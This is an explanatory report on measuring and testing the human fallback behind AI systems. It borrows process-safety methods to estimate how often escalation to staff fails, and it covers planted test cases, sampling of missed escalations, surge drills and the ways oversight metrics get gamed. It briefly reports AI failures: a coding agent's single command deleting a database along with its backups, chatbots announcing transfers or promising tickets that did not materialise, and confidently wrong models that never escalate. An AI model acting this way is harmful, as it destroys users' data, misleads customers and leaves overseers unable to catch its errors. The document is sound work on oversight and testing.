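Suppose a support team handles 1,000 cases a week. Of these, 700 are routine and take 4 minutes each, and 300 are hard and take 12 minutes each. A bot takes over all the routine ones. The team has lost 70% of its cases but only 44% of its work, because the hard cases take up 3,600 of the original 6,400 minutes. If the company cuts 70% of the staff, those who remain have nearly twice as much work as they have time for. If the company keeps the old target of 6.4 minutes a case, it pushes people to rush the cases that most need care.

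The arithmetic doesn't measure how it feels to spend all day on angry customers or doubtful diagnoses, and there is little direct evidence on that. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study from 1979 in which plant operators had less stress and better health when they could control the process well. They had more stress when events moved fast and they often couldn't act directly through their controls. A support agent who gets only disputed refunds and has to ask a supervisor to approve each one may be in a similar position, but the study found only a correlation, and in a different industry.

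In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers reported that when working with AI, they switched between tasks and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often, and reached deep focus or used a debugger less often. Finding and fixing bugs was practically unchanged, as was solving hard problems alone, though by a narrower margin. These reports don't quite fit the picture of people left with only hard problems. They are perceptions, but they suggest that fragmented attention deserves as much concern as difficulty.

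### Which remedies have evidence

**Regular unaided work** has the longest record. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. American rules require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. None of this proves that a given amount of practice is enough, and the Polish study suggests that it may not be.

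Companies also have a reason to let practice lapse. In Gan and Gan's model, which uses invented figures, a company with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it stops paying for practice. When the checker first fails, the company catches only 21.5%. With a weaker checker, it catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first cases. If people lose 10% of their ability each month and training takes four months to have an effect, the team needs to start with about 37% more ability than the minimum.

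Staff in the support team above could keep one routine case in ten. This would add 280 minutes of work a week, or about 8%, and give new employees easier cases to learn on. Some clinicians set aside such work for themselves. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a cancer doctor who prepares at least one radiotherapy plan a week without AI to stay in practice.

**Drills** suit emergencies that are too rare to learn from ordinary work. If a team of 40 gets 12 such cases a year, each person handles one about every three years. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional training. They also cite evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight, so a drill should make people diagnose the problem as well as carry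 out a procedure. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

**Planted test cases** expose reviewers to errors more often and let a supervisor give immediate feedback. There is better evidence that they measure alertness, as in the permission-prompt experiment, than that they improve it. Bainbridge warns against making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A safer method is to put a known error into the review queue, tell staff that this happens from time to time, and have software block any harm if someone approves the error.

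**Rotation and limits on caseload** have mostly indirect support. The half-hour limit is a reason to rotate people who only watch, but someone who has just arrived doesn't yet know what is going on. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Rotation therefore suits a queue of separate cases better than a long-running agent. No study here gives a specific caseload limit, so a team can lower its own until the number of reversed decisions stops falling.

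**Authority to overrule the system** is necessary but not sufficient, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were free to reject them. People also need time to check the system's answers and freedom to disagree without penalty. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan observe that it doesn't specify how to maintain that competence. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians overrule the AI, but this idea still needs testing. A low rate could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that people have stopped checking. To find out which, a team can have staff decide a sample of cases before they see the AI's answer.

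## Counting the human fallback as part of a safety function

Even well-practised staff get some cases wrong, and some cases never reach them. A company that relies on staff to catch its AI system's dangerous mistakes therefore needs to know how often the whole arrangement fails. Engineers in functional safety ask the same question about relief valves and emergency brakes.

The basic measure of a safety function is its probability of failure on demand. If a shut-off valve should have closed 200 times and stuck open twice, the probability is 0.01 and the risk reduction factor, its inverse, is 100. A plant that would have ten spills a year without the valve can expect one every ten years with it.

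Some faults stay hidden until someone tests for them. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the usual approximation for the chance that equipment will be down when needed, which is the yearly rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests, in years. If the link that alerts an on-call nurse breaks unnoticed once every five years on average, it will be down for about 10% of emergencies with yearly tests (0.2 × ½) and about 0.8% with monthly tests.

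When a person performs part of the safety function, engineers use the human error probability in place of the equipment figure. This substitution is imperfect. A test can show that a link works again, but Chambers sees no easy way to confirm that an operator is still as reliable as first estimated.

### Credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants have long counted on people to answer alarms. In layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply that by each safeguard's probability of failure, and compare the result with a target. For example, a tank-filling error might happen once every two years. If the operator fails to act on the alarm one time in ten and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years.

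A failure rate of one in ten is usually the best that can be claimed for a person. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an alarm with an operator response as a low-integrity safeguard when the claimed risk reduction factor is 10 or less. A company that claims more must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system and follow IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems. The standard allows an operator to be part of the system, but the sensor, alarm and valve can fail too, so the person must succeed more than nine times in ten for the whole arrangement to work nine times in ten.

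Companies disagree on how much credit to give an operator's response to an alarm. According to its abstract, *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found credit ranging from none to a factor of 100. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that a credited response has a 90% chance of success. A plant has to justify a factor of 10, which is not a measured average of human performance.

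The conditions for getting any credit translate fairly directly to an AI handoff.

| Condition | At a storage tank | In an AI handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alarm | A level sensor that the control system doesn't use | A check that doesn't rely on the model's own judgement |
| Clear action | Close a named valve | Stop the payment, or phone the patient |
| Enough time | The operator can finish before the tank overflows | The person can understand the case and act before harm occurs |
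| Training and records | Drills, and logs of past responses | Staged cases, and logs from alert to outcome |

Chambers adds that a safeguard has to "detect – think – do", and that companies often claim credit for detection alone. HSE would also refuse credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, has other demands on their time, or acts through equipment that belongs to another safeguard.

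Most AI escalation paths would fail the test of independence. When a model decides for itself whether to ask for help, the alarm depends on the same judgement that may be wrong. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and exploded in 2005, is similarly strict about people. In its simplest approach, if a person's error causes the initial problem, the company gets no credit for the same person answering the alarm. The company can claim credit for recovery only after a specialist has analysed how the person would discover the error and how much time would be left to correct it.

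Under the strict rule, a model's own request for help would not count as protection against that model's mistakes, although a request triggered by a fixed rule in separate software might. The less strict alternative is to measure how often the model fails to escalate dangerous cases and include those failures in the total, as in the chain calculation below.

### How many alarms a person can answer

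An operator who gets too many alarms can't give each one proper attention. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, sets a benchmark of no more than one alarm every ten minutes (six an hour) in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset (Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*). The automation company Emerson, citing the same guide and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, gives 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. The figures are compatible because six is the target and 12 is the limit.

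Real plants have far exceeded recommended alarm rates. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. At peak times, operators in those industries got 220 and 350 alarms in ten minutes, respectively. Under the definitions used by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm flood begins when operators get more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five.

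These limits come largely from the experience of companies on the standards committees, so they are sensible starting points more than measured thresholds. They also don't set a caseload for support staff, who may need six minutes for each escalation and would have no spare time at ten an hour. But they show that the credit applies to a person working under a particular load. A company that claims a factor of 10 based on quiet days can't assume the same factor during an outage.

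Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts in Claude Code shows that an overloaded approval step may add little protection. The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.2. The automatic check missed 11%, which gives a factor of about 9. Using both would have raised the factor to about 10.5 if their errors had been independent. But the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so the combined factor would have been about 9.6.

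### What carmakers may assume about drivers

Car engineers credit people differently. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, they rate each possible malfunction by how bad the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where those injuries could happen, and how well people could still avoid harm. The last rating, controllability, runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A better controllability rating lets the carmaker build the electronics to a less demanding level.

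For C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users must usually be able to avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. This is a share of people, while failure on demand is a share of events, so the figure should not be read as a risk reduction factor of 10. The rating also concerns average drivers, and the consultancy Kugler Maag points out that someone has to define "average". The definition matters a great deal in Level 3 cars, because a driver watching the road and one absorbed in a film have very different chances of avoiding a crash.

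According to EE World Online, engineers must always use C3 for a car with no human driver, so they can't assume that someone stepping in will reduce the risk. The same reasoning suits a coding agent that runs overnight, because its developer is asleep and can't step in, even if they are excellent at spotting dangerous commands.

### Estimating errors from tables

A company with no record of how often its own staff fail can estimate the rate with human reliability analysis. Three of the best-known methods come from nuclear and other high-hazard industries.

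THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, breaks a task into small steps. The analyst looks up an error probability for each step and adjusts it for stress and mistakes in earlier steps. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, starts from the error rate for a general type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes mistakes more likely. SPAR-H, developed for the American nuclear regulator, starts from an error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action, then adjusts both for eight factors such as time, stress and training.

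HEART estimates can depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. A routine, highly practised task has a base error rate of 2%, which a shortage of time can multiply by up to 11. The analyst judges how much of that maximum effect applies. An analyst who chooses 40% gets a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and an error rate of 10%, which is a risk reduction factor of 10. One who chooses 10% gets a multiplier of 2 and an error rate of 4%, which is a factor of 25.

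HSE warns that HEART needs an expert to apply it and that users can make mistakes with it. Chambers found that companies often took data from unsuitable sources, rarely analysed the actual task, and considered the operator separately from the equipment they used. Some did the whole analysis at a desk, with little idea of how the work was done. He also worries that looking for a number can distract engineers from preventing the error.

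The tables have a further weakness for AI handoffs. They predate this kind of work, so none of their base rates come from people reading a language model's fluent summary of a case. The methods are still useful for finding what to fix. If time pressure dominates the estimate under every reasonable assumption, the team should give people more time, whichever estimate is right. Kosmowski (2009) considers human reliability together with alarm system design, which makes sense because a confusing alarm raises the error rate of whoever has to answer it.

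### A chain with three links

Suppose an AI system meets 1,000 dangerous cases that it would get wrong by itself. It fails to escalate 10% of them. Staff fail to answer 5% of the escalated cases in time, and decide 10% of the rest wrongly.

| Link | Cases lost | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't escalate | 100 | 900 |
| Nobody answers in time | 45 | 855 |
| The person decides wrongly | about 86 | about 769 |

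The chain works in 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 77% of cases and fails in 23%, so the risk reduction factor is about 4.3. That is less than half the factor of 10 that a plant might claim for an operator and an alarm.

Each rate has to cover only dangerous cases. A system may escalate 90% of the cases it should but a much smaller share of the dangerous ones, particularly if it makes its worst mistakes confidently. The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

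| Improvement | Failures per 1,000 | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 231 | 4.3 |
| Halve late answers | 210 | 4.8 |
| Eliminate late answers | 190 | 5.3 |
| Halve missed escalations | 188 | 5.3 |
| Halve wrong decisions | 188 | 5.3 |
| Halve all three | 120 | 8.3 |

In this example, answering every case instantly would help slightly less than halving either of the other two failures. Yet response time is the easiest link to measure and probably the first that a manager would try to improve.

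Missed escalations also limit the risk reduction factor. If the system fails to escalate 10% of dangerous cases, the factor can't exceed 10, even with flawless staff. Making the system more cautious lowers that 10%, but it also sends staff more cases of every kind. If it halves missed escalations but raises late answers from 5% to 10%, the two effects cancel exactly. If late answers rise to 15%, the chain fails 27% of the time and is less safe than before. A team should therefore work out how many extra cases staff can handle before it changes the threshold. If staff are already busy, it's better to reduce wrong decisions by giving them better notes or more authority.

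### When the person's mistake follows from the system's

The calculation so far assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the AI's. But the operator often learns about the case from a summary the AI wrote, which can repeat the mistake the operator is supposed to catch.

Something similar happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the core melted. More operators in the same room, with the same instruments, might well have done the same.

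THERP includes a method for estimating such dependence. It was designed for one human error that follows another, so applying it to an AI summary and its reader is only an analogy. If a person normally errs at rate *N*, high dependence raises the rate after an earlier mistake to (1 + *N*)/2, and moderate dependence raises it to (1 + 6*N*)/7. For an operator who normally errs 10% of the time, the error rate would rise to 55% under high dependence and 23% under moderate dependence.

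Now suppose that 20% of the notes in the three-link example are misleading.

| How far the operator follows a misleading note | Wrong decisions on those cases | Wrong decisions overall | Chain fails | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 10% | 23% | 4.3 |
| Moderately | 23% | 13% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Highly | 55% | 19% | 31% | 3.3 |
| Completely | 100% | 28% | 38% | 2.6 |

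High dependence between human and AI errors is plausible. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were wrong about 55% of the time, and inexperienced ones about 80%, when the suggestion was wrong. A team that measures its staff's error rate with accurate notes or full transcripts will therefore overestimate how safe the live system is.

The value of adding a second reviewer also depends on how independent the reviewers are. Two independent reviewers who each err 10% of the time would both be wrong in 1% of cases, which would raise the factor from 4.3 to 6.5. If their errors were highly dependent, both would be wrong in 5.5% of cases, and the factor would rise only to 5.2. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that checking often reduces risk less than expected, partly because operators can be reluctant to check each other. The second reviewer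 should at least work from the original records instead of the AI's summary.

### Whether the number deserves to be used

Some engineers argue that a human layer should get credit if a company can show that it works. The American chemical industry's guidance has allowed this since 2001, and Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) criticises organisations that refuse such credit out of prejudice or because they don't trust their own analysts. A company also has less reason to measure or improve people's work if they get no credit however well they perform.

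A team can show that the human fallback works, but it takes effort. To be 95% confident that the fallback fails no more than one time in ten, the team needs 29 staged cases in a row without a failure. The cases have to be representative, and each has to run from the system's first sign of trouble to a completed action. That result would justify a risk reduction factor of 10 for the tested task and workload.

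The opposing argument is that nobody can list the tasks of a general-purpose assistant or keep its conditions fixed. A tank overflows in a few known ways, but a chatbot may get messages about a heart attack, a bank fraud and a suicidal teenager in the same minute, and its failure rate will be different for each. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 88% of its responses about worsening asthma and in none of its responses about four textbook emergencies. Any single failure rate for "medical emergencies" therefore depends on the mix of cases. So would a rate for the human fallback, because an operator who knows fraud well may know nothing about asthma. A model update can also change which cases the system escalates and how it describes them, so last month's measurements may no longer apply.

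The demand rate is also a problem, because the failure-on-demand targets in IEC 61511 are meant for safeguards that a plant needs about once a year or less, and a popular chatbot may need its fallback many times a day. When demands are more frequent than once a year, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures instead. If 200 of every 10,000 users have an emergency that the system would get wrong, a 23% failure rate leaves 46 of them without help. Among 100,000 users it leaves 460, with the same risk reduction factor. Nobody can calculate how many people go without help if the service doesn't know how many of its users are in danger.

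Chambers considers LOPA badly suited to complex systems because their safeguards tend to fail together. On balance, the sceptics are right about the assistant as a whole, but the engineers are right about narrow functions inside it. A function such as "a pharmacist blocks a renewal when two prescriptions conflict" is specific enough to measure. A company should give no numerical credit to "a human reviews anything risky", which is too vague to measure, although such a review may still be worth having. Even for a narrow function, a cautious builder would claim no more than the measured value and would measure again after every change of model.

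A low factor is tolerable when another safeguard can catch what the person misses. Before the Buncefield explosion, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to catch its failures. According to Chambers, sites afterwards kept both roles but added an electromechanical safeguard as the final layer. For a coding agent, the final layer can be a backup. If the approval step has a factor of 4.3 and the backup restores the data 99 times in 100, the combined factor is about 430, provided the two fail independently. At PocketOS they did not fail independently, because a single command deleted both the database and its backups.

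### Oversight on paper and blame in practice

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't specify how reliable it must be. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

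Article 14 doesn't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also gives credit scoring and sorting job applications as examples. An ordinary refund bot or coding agent would usually fall outside Annex III.

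A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance without finding out how often people catch the system's errors. The word "effectively" arguably requires more, and a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. But only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. Companies therefore have little official guidance on what counts as evidence of effective oversight.

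Green (2021) argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. As a result, the policies create a false sense of security. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

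Green's proposal is for government, and a company choosing a support bot has no equivalent of democratic approval. But the company should still test whether people catch the bot's mistakes before it uses their presence as a reason to launch. Green's evidence also doesn't show that every form of oversight fails. A fallback with a factor of 4.3 still prevents three quarters of the harm, but it is dangerous to assume that it prevents nearly all of it.

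Overestimating the human fallback also puts the operator at risk. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Early news coverage of Three Mile Island concentrated on operator error, though the information in the control room had been misleading. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, faced a possible manslaughter charge when Elish was writing.

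The same could happen to a nurse who has two minutes for each case and relies on a summary that omits the vital symptom. Her name is on the decision, so an investigation may look no further than her. A company can guard against this by saving exactly what the operator saw and when, how many other cases were waiting, and what they had authority to do. An investigator can then ask whether a competent person in that position could have prevented the harm. If not, the company should count the case as a failure of the system's design, which retraining the nurse won't fix.

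## Testing and monitoring the escalation path

To learn how often its escalation path fails, a team needs both to plant test cases whose right outcome it already knows and to check a random sample of real conversations. If one user in 10,000 is suicidal, a sample of 500 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including such a user, so the team has to plant that case. The random sample can include kinds of cases that the writers of the planted ones didn't think of.

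1. **List the cases that must reach a person.** The law, company policy, complaints and past incidents are the main sources. Each entry needs a deadline and the action that would settle it, such as "card blocked within ten minutes".
2. **Write planted cases** in the words real users would choose. Add similar cases that the system should keep, or a system that escalates everything will get full marks.
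3. **Send them through the live path**, at night and at busy times too, and follow each one until a person has completed the right action. A refund can go to a card the company owns. A medical case can end when the nurse decides to call an ambulance.
4. **Sample live traffic**, including cases the system settled itself.
5. **Repeat the tests** after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the staffing.

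### Following a case to a completed action

Many automated tests stop when the AI announces a transfer. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the simulated caller is told to hang up once the agent says the transfer is happening. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tells its language-model judge not to treat an announced transfer as a made-up action unless the agent had a transfer tool. These rules are reasonable for comparing models, but a company that copied them could pass a chatbot like the one that promised Daniel Fisk Bennett a ticket.

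*SCOPE* (2026) comes closer to what a team needs because it checks separately whether a conversation called for a person and whether the agent's last reply provided one. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as providing a person, but promising that someone will be in touch does, so the team still has to check whether anyone contacted the customer.

The American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, has long tested insurers' call centres with planted calls. The caller asks, "Are you the right person to answer questions about…?", and the call fails if nobody suitable comes to the phone in time. In *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring*, Chavez-Valdez (2021) explains that a recording asking the caller to leave a number also counts as a failure. The memo advises insurers to test every number themselves, from outside their own phone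 system and with more than one caller at once. Tests of AI handoffs should work the same way, but continue until the problem is solved.

The team should define what counts as a success, a failure and an invalid test before it starts testing. In one Medicare test, a French-speaking caller reached a representative, said "Hello?" once and heard silence until the line closed about eight minutes later. The agency scored the call as a failure, which lowered the ratings of several UnitedHealthcare plans. In *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ordered the agency to recalculate the ratings without the call, because the caller had never asked the question that the agency's rules required. UnitedHealthcare put its lost bonus payments at $190 million, according to Becker's *CMS ups UnitedHealth,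 Centene star ratings after court challenges*, and the agency planned to appeal. A company testing itself should still investigate a call like this, because a real customer would have got no help.

Scores should be based on facts as well as testers' impressions. For the Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025), mystery shoppers contacted ten British banks and lenders 190 times. Half of those who chatted with a person felt the firm had addressed signs of vulnerability, compared with 31% of those who chatted with a bot. One shopper had to rephrase a question or pick from a list eight times before the bot offered a handoff to a person. These shoppers were unusually confident with technology, so other customers may fare worse. If testers also presented a case with a known answer, they could check whether the help was correct.

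Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends testing the people who review AI decisions. Its *Human review* suggests mystery shopping, which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful. The ICO also expects a written test plan with a sampling method, a sample size and an acceptable error rate, but lets each organisation set the numbers.

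### Estimating the misses that nobody reported

Staff rarely check the cases the system doesn't escalate, so a missed escalation looks like a success in the logs unless the user complains. Medical researchers have the same problem with software that searches patient records for a disease, because doctors tend to check only the patients it flags. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) check every flagged patient and a random sample of the others, then scale up the sample's results to represent all the unflagged patients.

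Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and escalates 500. Reviewers find that 400 of those 500 needed a person. They also check 500 of the 9,500 cases the system kept, and find 5 that it should have escalated.

| | Escalated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 9,500 |
| Cases checked | 500 | 500 |
| Needed a person, among those checked | 400 | 5 |
| Needed a person, estimated total | 400 | 95 |

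The sample covers 500 of the 9,500 kept cases, so each sampled case represents 19, and the 5 misses found imply about 95 in total. The system therefore caught 400 of roughly 495 cases that needed a person, or 81%. Counting only the checked cases, without weighting the sample, would give 400 of 405, or 99%.

The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 5 misses. Tang and colleagues' method gives a 95% range of about 41 to 221 missed cases, so the system may have caught between 64% and 91%. A more cautious exact calculation puts the lower end at about 31. If the team checked 2,000 kept cases and found 20 misses, the estimate would still be 95, but the range would narrow to about 64 to 140.

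The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, but even a low error rate can distort the result when misses are rare. If reviewers wrongly label as misses 1% of the cases the system was right to keep, they will report about 5 misses in a sample of 500 even when the system has missed nothing. A second person should check each apparent miss without knowing the first verdict. The team can also add a few known misses to the sample to see how many of them the reviewers overlook.

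Needless escalations require review too, because an operator's involvement doesn't prove that the system needed help. Discussing the San Francisco power cut with its regulator, Waymo said that unless experts review each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it got.

Checking the most suspicious cases finds more errors per hour than checking at random, but the results can't be extrapolated to all cases as random results can. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests ways to choose which AI decisions to check, with the aim of keeping the overall error rate below a set limit with less work. A team can use such a method to catch errors and keep a smaller random sample to estimate how common they are. Tang and colleagues also allow heavier sampling of high-risk groups after a random pilot, provided each group's chance of selection is known.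 In their simulations, this improved the estimate when misses were concentrated in certain groups but helped little when the risk scores were uninformative.

### How many planted cases are enough

To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs about 300 planted cases in a row without a miss. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 299 clean results would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same figure for AI safety tests. After *n* clean cases, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

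| Planted cases, none missed | The miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the system misses one case, the team needs 473 cases in total to make the 1% claim, and if it misses two, the team needs 628. The team should set the number of cases before testing begins. Repairing the system after a miss and rerunning the same cases until they all pass proves only that the system can handle those cases.

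The 300 cases also have to differ from each other and be typical of real ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times and found that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures, while 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had none. Running 30 scenarios ten times each therefore gives much weaker evidence than running 300 scenarios once. Some repetition is still useful, because a system may escalate a case in one run and not in the next.

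The rule applies separately to each group, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects of medicines. If a team divides 300 clean cases equally among six kinds of emergency, each kind has 50 cases, and its miss rate could still be almost 6%.

Testing the whole path 300 times, at six minutes a case, takes 30 hours of operators' time. A sensible compromise is to run 299 cases through the software alone, to check whether it escalates, and follow 59 through to a completed action. If none fails, the team can claim a miss rate below 1% for the trigger and a failure rate below 5% for the whole path.

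Counting becomes impractical for much rarer failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which isn't enough to establish the failure rate. Its method alters the model's output probabilities to make failures more common, then estimates the original rate from the failures that appear. This may help a laboratory studying its own model, but it can't measure whether a nurse answers the phone. If even one failure in 1,000 would be unacceptable, a builder needs a further safeguard, because planted cases alone can't show that the escalation path is reliable enough.

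### Measures for each link, and how people game them

A team that reports only one measure will tend to improve it while letting other measures get worse. Each step in the escalation path needs its own measure, with a check that makes the measure harder to manipulate.

| Measure | How to game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Plant only easy cases | Have someone outside the team write them |
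| Needless escalations | Count every case that staff touched as necessary | Have reviewers judge whether the system could have settled it |
| Alerts that arrive | Count messages sent | Count tickets that an operator can open |
| Time to pick up | Accept cases automatically, then let them wait | Time from the user's request to a person's first relevant action, and count unanswered cases as late |
| Time to understand | Paste the AI's summary back as a restatement | Compare the restatement with facts that the summary left out |
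| Correct decisions | Mark agreement with the AI as correct | Plant cases with a wrong recommendation |
| Repeat contacts | Make it harder to get in touch again | Link chat, phone and email records, and check that the promised action happened |

The team should also record what triggered each escalation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that when the AI escalated because a question was beyond its abilities, repeat contacts and ratings were about the same as in fully human chats. When software escalated only after detecting frustration, chats were longer and results were worse. Results were better when staff stepped in before the software detected frustration. The three groups of customers probably had different problems, so timing may not explain the whole difference, but an average over all escalations would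 have hidden it.

Software can score some of these measures more reliably than others. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that automated judges agreed with people on 76% to 92% of objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. People should therefore read a sample of the conversations in which a customer's distress should have led to a handoff.

### When the escalation rate changes suddenly

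A change in the escalation rate tells a team where to look, but not whether the system has improved.

| Change | Possible good or harmless cause | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise | A new product brings unfamiliar questions, or a new rule sends more cases to staff | A tool has failed, or an updated model is too cautious |
| Sudden fall | The team has fixed a common problem | An updated model is overconfident, a trigger has broken, or users can't find the way to a person |

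A persistently high rate can also point to missing tools, gaps in the system's information or unclear policies, according to *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*.

tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed*, a practitioner's blog post, calls the rate the most honest signal of what an agent can do. That is too generous, because an agent that fails confidently doesn't escalate. The post's practical advice is better. It recommends comparing the last six hours and the last seven days with the normal rate, and separating cases that policy reserves for people from those the agent tried and failed to settle. Policy cases should stay roughly constant from one model version to the next, so a change there suggests a routing fault.

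Weekly escalation counts vary partly by chance. With 10,000 cases a week and a steady 5% escalation rate, the count would fall between about 457 and 543 in most weeks. A stable total can also hide a serious change. If an update cuts fraud escalations from 100 to 40 and raises returns escalations from 400 to 460, the total is still 500.

Before a model update, the team should run the planted cases on both versions. It can then run the new version on copies of live cases, without letting it act on them, and have people review the cases that only one version would escalate. After the switch, the team should check a new random sample of cases the AI didn't escalate, particularly if the escalation rate has fallen, because a lower rate is an improvement only if missed escalations haven't risen.

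### Drills for surges, absent staff and broken transfers

In a **surge drill**, the team adds many similar cases to normal traffic. For the eight-person team described earlier, 90 staged cases in half an hour would reproduce the payment outage. The drill tests whether software groups the cases, whether urgent ones still reach someone in time and whether the reserves arrive. A drill on the live queue could harm real customers, so the first one should use a copy. A live drill needs extra staff on duty and a stopping rule, such as ending the drill if any real urgent case waits over two minutes.

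One test simulates absent staff by having an operator stay signed in but not answer. The software should detect this, alert a second person and put the case into its safe waiting state before the deadline. In a harder version, the only person authorized to approve refunds is unavailable, or the whole night shift is.

Engineers can test how the AI handles a broken transfer by making the ticket system reject a request, then making it accept one and deliver it to a queue that nobody watches. The second fault is harder to detect because the software gets a valid ticket number. The team checks what the AI tells the user in each case and how long it takes anyone to notice. IT Brief New Zealand reports a study by the software company Parloa in which transfers to a person worked only 10% of the time after an automated chat had failed. Parloa sells customer-service AI, so readers should treat the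 figure with caution, but any company can run the same test on its own transfers.

A drill should also include switching the AI off and working without it. The ICO suggests agreeing how long a fallback can be used while developers repair the system. If staff can cope for two hours and a repair usually takes a day, the company needs a plan for the remaining 22 hours.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Ask for | Withhold approval if |
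|---|---|
| The list of cases that must reach a person, with deadlines | It says only "anything risky", or nothing outside the model enforces it |
| Planted-case results for each kind of case | The tests end when the AI announces a transfer |
| The estimated number of missed escalations, with its range | Nobody has checked a random sample of kept cases |
| The number of different scenarios behind any claimed miss rate | A few scenarios, repeated many times, make up the total |
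| Times from request to completed action, including the slowest 5% | The figures leave out unanswered cases |
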